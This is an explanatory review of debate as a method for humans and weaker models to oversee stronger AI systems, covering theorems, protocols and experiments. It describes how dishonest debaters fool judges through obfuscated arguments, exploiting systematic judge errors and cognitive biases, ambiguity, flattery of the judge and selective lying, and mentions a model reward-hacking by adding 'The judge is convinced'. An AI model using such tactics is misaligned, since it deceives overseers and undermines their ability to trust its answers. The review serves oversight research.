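Irving and colleagues support the argument with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

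Alone, this judge can answer only questions that it can work out for itself. If one model gives it an answer with evidence, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. If two models debate, and the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in many board games.

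In symbols, the correct answer to a question q is "yes" if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

H is the judge's verdict, and the x's are the statements that Alice and Bob make in turn. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice wins if there is an opening statement such that, for every reply Bob could make, there is a further statement for her, and so on until the judge says yes. Every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, so for each one there is a judge that reaches the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

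Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge can do. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

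But Bob must know which half contains the error, so he has to be able to count primes himself. This is easy for a computer when the range ends at a million. For a range of 300-digit numbers, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes they play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake.

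Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to show that what debate can supervise need not be limited by the judge's abilities, only by the models' abilities and the developers' skill in training them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the theory should centre on learning. A theorem about perfect players doesn't show that a model can learn to play well from the judge's verdicts.

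The 2018 image experiment gives little support to the theorem either. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an improved version that compares debate with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer without an opponent. When the judge was fixed, accuracy fell under consultancy as the model became more capable, but not under debate. But debate did barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The opponent seemed mainly to prevent reward hacking, not to help the judge with a problem too complex for it. When the judge was also trained, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

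### Tricks that human debaters found

In 2019 Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models, as described in *Writeup*. If a layperson can't get honest answers from a physicist by judging debates, the method is unlikely to work on a model that knows more than any physicist. The team used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other could use any means to defend a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

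Early debates, in which people could write what they liked, fell well short of this. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. The dishonest debaters could avoid the question instead of refuting anything. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, to stall and take control of the discussion.

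Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the other side objects to some of them. The debate then moves to one disputed objection, and the process repeats until only a narrow point is left for the judge, whose decision on it settles the whole debate.

The new format made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but water spills over only if the total displacement of ice and trapped air increases. The debater could defend each step by choosing the meaning that made it true. The judge couldn't just penalize ambiguity, because the honest debater also had only 250 characters for each argument and couldn't define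 every term.

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute. If it gives "the iceberg" one fixed meaning, the honest debater can attack the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so one proposed version for humans used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. The proof relies on the debaters being copies of each other, so that each can predict what the other would say. The premise of equal ability therefore matters even more here than in the original game.

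The team also had to change the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the better prediction wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score corrects this:

score = log(dishonest debater's probability for the outcome / honest debater's probability for the outcome)

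With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

The researchers ran these experiments to find weaknesses, and stopped working on each version once they had found a way to break it. The results show that people can often defend a lie successfully under loose rules, and that better rules can prevent particular tricks. This gave the team some hope until it found a trick it couldn't prevent.

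### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a false argument with a flaw that an equally able opponent can't locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments, and said they had no solution to the problem.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, illustrates the problem. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the debate continued to ever smaller ranges, picking a range that contains a factor each time would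 mean factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that it is easy to test whether a number is prime but hard to factor it, so the debater's inability to point to the error proves little. The physics debates worried Barnes and Christiano more, because they could construct false arguments for every question they studied and saw no way to tell those arguments from honest ones.

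A debater defending a false statement F doesn't have to know where the flaw in its argument is. It can pick another statement, A, that is equally likely to be true or false, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise, so exactly one is wrong, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with new statements, producing four claims of which one is false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds.

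#### An argument with 1,000 steps

Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps that all look equally plausible, and exactly one is wrong. The honest challenger knows there is an error but not where it is, and can contest only one step, so the chance of picking the flawed one is 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge examines a sound step and the liar wins.

Now suppose a different argument has 1,000 steps with no errors. A dishonest challenger says there must be a mistake somewhere and contests a step at random. The judge hears almost the same debate as before. In both cases, one side presents a long argument, the other insists it contains an error, and the step they examine turns out to be sound.

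A slightly unreliable judge makes things worse. If the judge wrongly decides 1% of steps, the debater with the sound argument loses 1% of debates. The liar loses about 1.1%, with 1% due to the judge's mistakes and only 0.1% due to the real flaw. Training a model on these verdicts would reward honesty barely more than lying.

The debate would have to be repeated hundreds or thousands of times for repetition to help. With a perfect judge and a new random choice each time, the challenger needs about 690 debates for an even chance of finding the flaw and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. Checking all 1,000 steps would be quicker. Barnes and Christiano similarly point out that with this much computing power, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every line.

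Assuming the debaters are equally able doesn't help here, because neither debater knows where the flaw is. Creating an argument with a hidden flaw is much easier than finding the flaw, so two equally able models can have very different chances of winning. This contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for long arguments in which every step must hold.

Barnes and Christiano give up the PSPACE result for debaters with limited computing power. They think such debaters can establish only what a judge could check if a debater wrote out the entire argument, a class of problems called MA. Debate is still useful for arguments too long for an unaided person to follow, but they believe that many important decisions lack such arguments. An expert may know the answer from long experience but be unable to justify it in steps a layperson can check. The premise that hard questions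 break into simple parts may also be false for such knowledge.

The evidence comes from a small set of physics questions and from people, who may be better or worse at debating this way than models. When someone asked in the comments under the post whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. But the logical construction doesn't depend on physics or human psychology, so a solution has to change the rules of the debate.

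### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed such a change. The challenger no longer has to find the flaw and instead only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The other debater must then show that these estimates are wrong. The procedure is as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. Alice receives a small reward that is likelier the more Bob agrees with her.
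2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they make the main claim true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
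5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim, with larger rewards each time.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining subclaim, and the program compares the verdict with Bob's probability.

Apart from the growing multiplier, Alice's reward in the last round is

s · (v − p)

Here, s is 1 if she said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The verdict v is 1 for true and 0 for false, and p is Bob's probability. Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign.

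This removes the liar's advantage in the 1,000-step example. Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, so he gives each one a 99.9% chance of being right. If Alice picks a step at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

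However, the rule disadvantages honest provers. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but Bob wrongly insists that one is false and again gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice can now win every time, but she gains only 0.001. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, yet he receives almost no penalty because his estimate for each step is only slightly off.

#### The stability condition

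Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then the conclusion must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

ρ measures how fragile the argument is. It has to cover every way the changes could occur together, including the most damaging one. For example, suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and exactly one of them, chosen at random, fails. Each step fails with probability 0.001, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 1,000.

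| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps must be right | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | 50 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | about 4 |

In the last case, 17 of the 66 favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result. If those 17 are chosen at random, each favourable study has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

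Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument if she can answer all its subclaims correctly. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not. Rejecting unstable arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it rejects some true claims without accepting more false ones. For mathematics, where a single wrong step usually invalidates a proof, they suggest having a computer check the proof and using debate only for less exact claims.

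The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the wrong side can still win some of them. Bob also needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof that this strategy exists uses a method that requires the right answers, so nobody can use that method to build Bob.

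The original 2025 theorem also mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one subclaim is given the others. A revised version from July 2026 uses each subclaim's separate probability. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are now coauthors.

#### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

Those three researchers also helped develop a replacement, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

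If Alice is lying, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim. Over d rounds, Bob's chance of catching her is at least

1 / ρᵈ

Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for three rounds. Checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. If Alice always says that two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4 and Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once.

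This protocol works on individual questions, not only on average, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on what Alice does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But they prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. When the best available argument has fragility ρ in each of d rounds, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ questions to the judge.

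A claim that can be supported only by 1,000 necessary steps therefore requires about 1,000 questions, as many as checking every step. The new protocols thus protect judges from obfuscated arguments mainly by rejecting arguments that need every one of many steps to be correct. How much this limits debate depends on how many important truths have sturdier arguments, which can't be determined from the theorems. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people's judgements are imprecise and an argument that depends on every one of them deserves suspicion anyway.

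### An attempt to train models on it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. A small Llama model with a billion parameters played each role, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as judges. They trained the estimator after every round to match the judge's verdicts, and the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, for up to 100 rounds.

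Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting model remained almost flat, so training had hardly changed the prover. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, even though the largest was trained for 120 rounds over four days. In a sample debate with the three-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

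Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn from them, and that the failures aren't just a matter of scale. Their results don't establish this. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts isn't playing the game the theorem describes, and larger models might be able to break claims down this way. The abstract mentions agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the reported training curves mostly show agents that barely changed. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments.

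The result does support the objection that the theory neglects learning. The theorem establishes which strategies would win, but a model has to discover them from rewards that may be small and noisy. The prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so even with ρ at 4, a three-round debate guarantees an honest prover only 1/256. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone and checking that the models can produce coherent subclaims before having the prover and estimator compete.

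### Errors that the judge makes every time

All of these theorems assume that the judge's verdict on a simple claim is correct. Occasional random errors do limited damage because adding judges can correct them, but adding judges can't correct an error they all share. This is why panels of graders did little to improve the jailbreak tests.

A liar can exploit such an error when a debate narrows down to one point. Suppose that a judge can decide 1,000 simple claims and is always wrong about ten of them. If debates ended on random claims, only 1% would go wrong, but the debaters influence where the debate ends. A liar can build an argument in which everything is true except one branch, and that branch leads to a claim the judge wrongly believes, such as that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum. The honest debater traces the flaw to that claim and loses there. Attacking the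 rest of the argument wouldn't help, because the rest is true.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this form of judge hacking in a 2026 paper on recursive debate, which repeatedly moves to a smaller part of the question. They showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a judge should be tested on the worst claims a liar could steer the debate towards, since a good average score may hide the few errors that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list systematic human error as a problem their protocol leaves open.

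An experiment with people suggests that such errors are easy to provoke. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by using longer arguments, technical jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that shapes how people see later evidence. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but these tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

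The study had too few participants to show an effect for any single style. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and none away from it, so the average effect in unselected debates may be smaller. The styles helped whichever side used them, including the honest one. The effects might cancel out if both sides used them, but no debate tested this. Even so, a debater trained to win would have a reason to learn to use jargon as well as evidence.

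AI judges have weaknesses too. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without an opponent learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries whose members have different weaknesses, so that a claim that fools one judge may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues tried this with AI judges, some of which they had prompted to hold a false belief about the subject. After a debate, panels of seven judges discussed the question. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

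Adding judges didn't help by itself, since panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. The mixed panels differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity matters. The debaters also defended positions the researchers had assigned and didn't search for claims that a whole jury would get wrong, which a model trained against a jury would have a reason to do.

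## Experiments with judges who hear a misleading debater

Most debate experiments are simpler than the games in the theorems. Researchers take a question with two possible answers, assign the right one to one debater and the wrong one to the other, and count how often a judge picks correctly. They don't train the models during the test, so the dishonest debater argues only as well as it already can. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single speaker defends the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise.

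A judge in these tests may choose the wrong answer after missing a fact that would settle the question, already believing that answer, or being swayed by how the misleading debater presents it. The opposing debater can easily supply a missing fact, but it is less clear that they can change a belief the judge already holds or stop the judge from favouring whoever speaks last.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

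The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Parrish and colleagues used it in 2022 with people as debaters and judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that one or two rounds of argument didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Two later studies had more success by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations, which software checked against the original. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater and had another model choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

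| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time without help, and their AI judges 48%. GPT-4 probably did badly as a debater in the 2023 study because it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did and often repeated quotations.

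Debate suits this kind of task because the judge starts with almost no information and one quotation can decide the question. In a debate, an opponent can supply the quotation that a lying consultant would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The quotations must be checked, because otherwise, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

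Consultancy is also an easy method to beat. If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability h and a lying one with probability d, then

accuracy = ½ · h + ½ · (1 − d)

If a consultant is persuasive enough to win every time, h and d both equal 1 and the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell as they selected for more persuasive consultants, but rose as they selected for more persuasive debaters.

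### Questions the judge can see in full

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study compared debate with a harder baseline, the judge answering alone. It used nine sets of questions. Some came with an article that only the debaters could read, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It beat the unaided judge mainly on the hidden-article questions, and judges who could read the article did better still. On the other tasks, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. A judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate than alone, perhaps because an argument for the wrong answer can only do harm when the other debater has no missing fact to reveal.

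Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for when an opponent still helps. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is another copy of that model, says whether it agrees, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. They did not assign either debater a false answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions that a program can check.

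They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, right or wrong, precision and recall combine into

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge is accurate 70% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution unopposed. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, in a sample of verdicts that turned out correct.

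| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

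In the three pairings that showed a gain, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because both conditions were missing from the same two pairings, the study doesn't show whether either is enough by itself, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first Qwen result to 7.3 points. Under the original prompt, replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the same result to 3.3 points, because that judge did well without a critic.

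The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The remaining errors were largely the critic's, because judges usually missed the flaws that the critic missed. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own, and critics more often let a wrong solution pass than objected to a right one. Mistakes on the puzzles mostly came from accepting the proposer's framing of the problem, and mistakes on the code from taking shortcuts. Some judges instead rejected correct solutions. One judge, whose prompt demanded independent checking, invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and rejected solutions that both debaters had correctly accepted.

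A judge that follows its critic so closely could be misled if the critic lied. Elasky and colleagues did not instruct their critics to mislead, so nobody knows whether the judges' checking would have caught a false objection.

The whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and a second consultant defending a separate solution didn't produce it. Later rounds made no measurable difference. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had also found no effect from the number of rounds. The judge in these experiments reads the entire exchange and decides the original question rather than one small point, so this result is weaker evidence against the theory than it would otherwise be.

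### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject in which they would have a stake, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

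Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's advantage over consultancy. That advantage is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%.

Judges who started with the right answer often abandoned it when a lone consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of their final answers were right, and the figure was 39.5% among mainstream judges. Having an opponent argue for the right answer prevented many of these errors. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but 8.6% of debates, even though every debate included someone arguing for the wrong answer.

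Whether debate overcame prior belief is less clear. Sceptics and mainstream judges began with almost the same accuracy (62.0% and 64.2% in the debate sessions), so their general views can't have decided many of their answers. GPT-4o also had reference sources to cite, so some judges who changed their minds may have learned a new fact, as judges do in the hidden-story experiments.

#### People and models as judges in 2026

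In October 2026 Carro and colleagues used general and specific beliefs that were more closely linked. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

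The study had 507 human judges, divided among five conditions. When a single judge answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Those percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the debate result amounts to about 15 extra correct answers. Part of the rise may not be due to the arguments, because the debate group started below chance. If everyone in it had guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50% on average. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be chance in groups of this size. Better evidence for debate comes from people who read one before joining a discussion group. They started at 52.0% and reached 63.0%, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

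Judges' confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident in their final answer were right 74% of the time. A developer could train only on such verdicts, but would have fewer of them.

The AI judges already knew much of the material. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers hadn't prompted them to hold any particular belief:

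| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, ended up about as accurate as guessing. Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after consultancy as well, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so having an opponent made no clear difference for this judge.

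Carro and colleagues then told the AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate often made judges with a false belief less accurate. Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may reflect instruction-following more than belief. The prompt asked the judge to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, so a judge that kept a false answer may have been playing its role without being fooled.

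Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That also fits the results with human judges, who knew little about these subjects. The researchers call this tentative because they didn't vary how much the judges knew.

### Juries

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Suppose three judges vote and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

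3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.6 this is about 65%, and for p = 0.4 it is about 35%. Voting therefore amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong.

Carro and colleagues' results with human judges look like this kind of amplification. When they grouped the individual answers they had already collected and counted votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for people in the study. Groups of people who discussed the debate they had read did not improve, staying at about 62% to 63%. A separate set of people discussed it with two AI models that took opposite sides, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

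Juries help less when their members make the same mistakes, as was true of the panels of jailbreak graders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that asking one model for several verdicts adds little for this reason. They also warn that a verdict can change after a discussion because of how software reads the judge's output, so researchers need records of that step before they credit the arguments for the change.

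Conformity was a further problem when identical models discussed a case. In one set of panels, Carro and colleagues gave two copies of Sonnet 4 one belief and a third copy the opposite belief. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time.

This would do no harm if wrong minorities gave way more readily than right ones, but only the mixed panels behaved that way:

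| Panel | Right minority judges who switched | Wrong minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of three identical models, minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they were slightly more confident. The false arguments may have been more convincing, or the models may have held on more firmly to the false beliefs they had been given in their prompts. The contrast between identical and mixed panels is clear only with seven judges and could be chance with three.

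Requiring the judges to agree reduced accuracy the most. With three identical judges, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where two of the three began with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so a single judge primed with a falsehood could sometimes overturn a correct majority. When several copies of a model serve as a jury, it is better to count their votes without letting them confer.

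### Speaking last and flattering the judge

Persuasion is easiest to see on questions that facts can't settle. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models. That speaker can answer everything the first one said and makes a last statement that nobody can rebut.

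In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debates where the two sides took turns and debates where they spoke at the same time. Their questions had right answers, so the judges had more to go on than the order of speeches. Order effects are easy to counter in any case, by having both sides write at the same time and then showing the judge the transcript in both orders.

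The 2025 study also tested whether debaters would flatter the judge. Before choosing a side, each model read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, and seldom did so without the description. This shows that models will choose a position to suit the listener even when they haven't been trained to win debates. The experiment didn't test whether flattery works, because the actual judge didn't have the described personality and was told to be objective.

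It is hard to measure how many wrong verdicts come from persuasion rather than from ignorance or prior belief. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates their judges got wrong, about two dozen, and recorded one or more reasons for each error. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, and in 8% rhetoric or style had swayed the judge. Missing evidence was the most common of these causes even though the debaters were experienced and the judge could ask questions.

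The 8% may be too low, because people reading a transcript can spot an omitted quotation more easily than the effect of a confident tone. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the style, which was enough to change verdicts. Changing one factor at a time could also separate the other causes. Giving the judge the full text would rule out missing information, and recording the judge's answer beforehand would show whether the judge was already wrong. No experiment described here combines all these controls with the same judges and questions.

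### Assigned lies and chosen lies

A model that defends a false answer because a researcher told it to is a poor stand-in for one that misleads without being told to, partly because it may be bad at lying. Developers train their models to be honest, and in the 2023 study GPT-4's lies as a consultant were clumsy enough to give it away. People judging it were right 87% of the time when it was lying and 74% when it was telling the truth. When human consultants lied, judges were right 60% of the time.

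In the 2025 study, all four models won more often when they defended what they already believed. Carro and colleagues count this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also means that a debater assigned to lie has a disadvantage that a sincerely mistaken model wouldn't have, and that a practised liar might not have either. However, another model that compared individual arguments rated those written against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so the disadvantage doesn't come from obviously worse writing.

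Assigning the answers also prevents a liar from choosing where to lie. Half of all assigned answers are false, including many that are easy to refute, and the judge knows that one of the two debaters must be wrong. A model that wanted to mislead could tell the truth nearly all the time and lie only where it expected to succeed. Suppose a consultant fools the judge with 40% of its lies and the judge accepts 88% of its true answers, as Michael and colleagues' figures for human consultants roughly imply. If half of the consultant's answers are lies, the judge is right 74% of the time. If one in twenty is a lie, the judge is right about 87% of the time, so the method looks better, but 40% of the lies still succeed. In practice a larger share might succeed, because a judge who has come to trust the consultant has less reason to check.

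Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing selective lying in 2024 by selecting the sessions in which a model happened to be defending the answer it would have given anyway. When the model argued without an opponent, the judge was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. The wrong answers were honest mistakes, but they are a better model of selective lying in one respect, because a capable model's mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where a judge is also likely to be weak.

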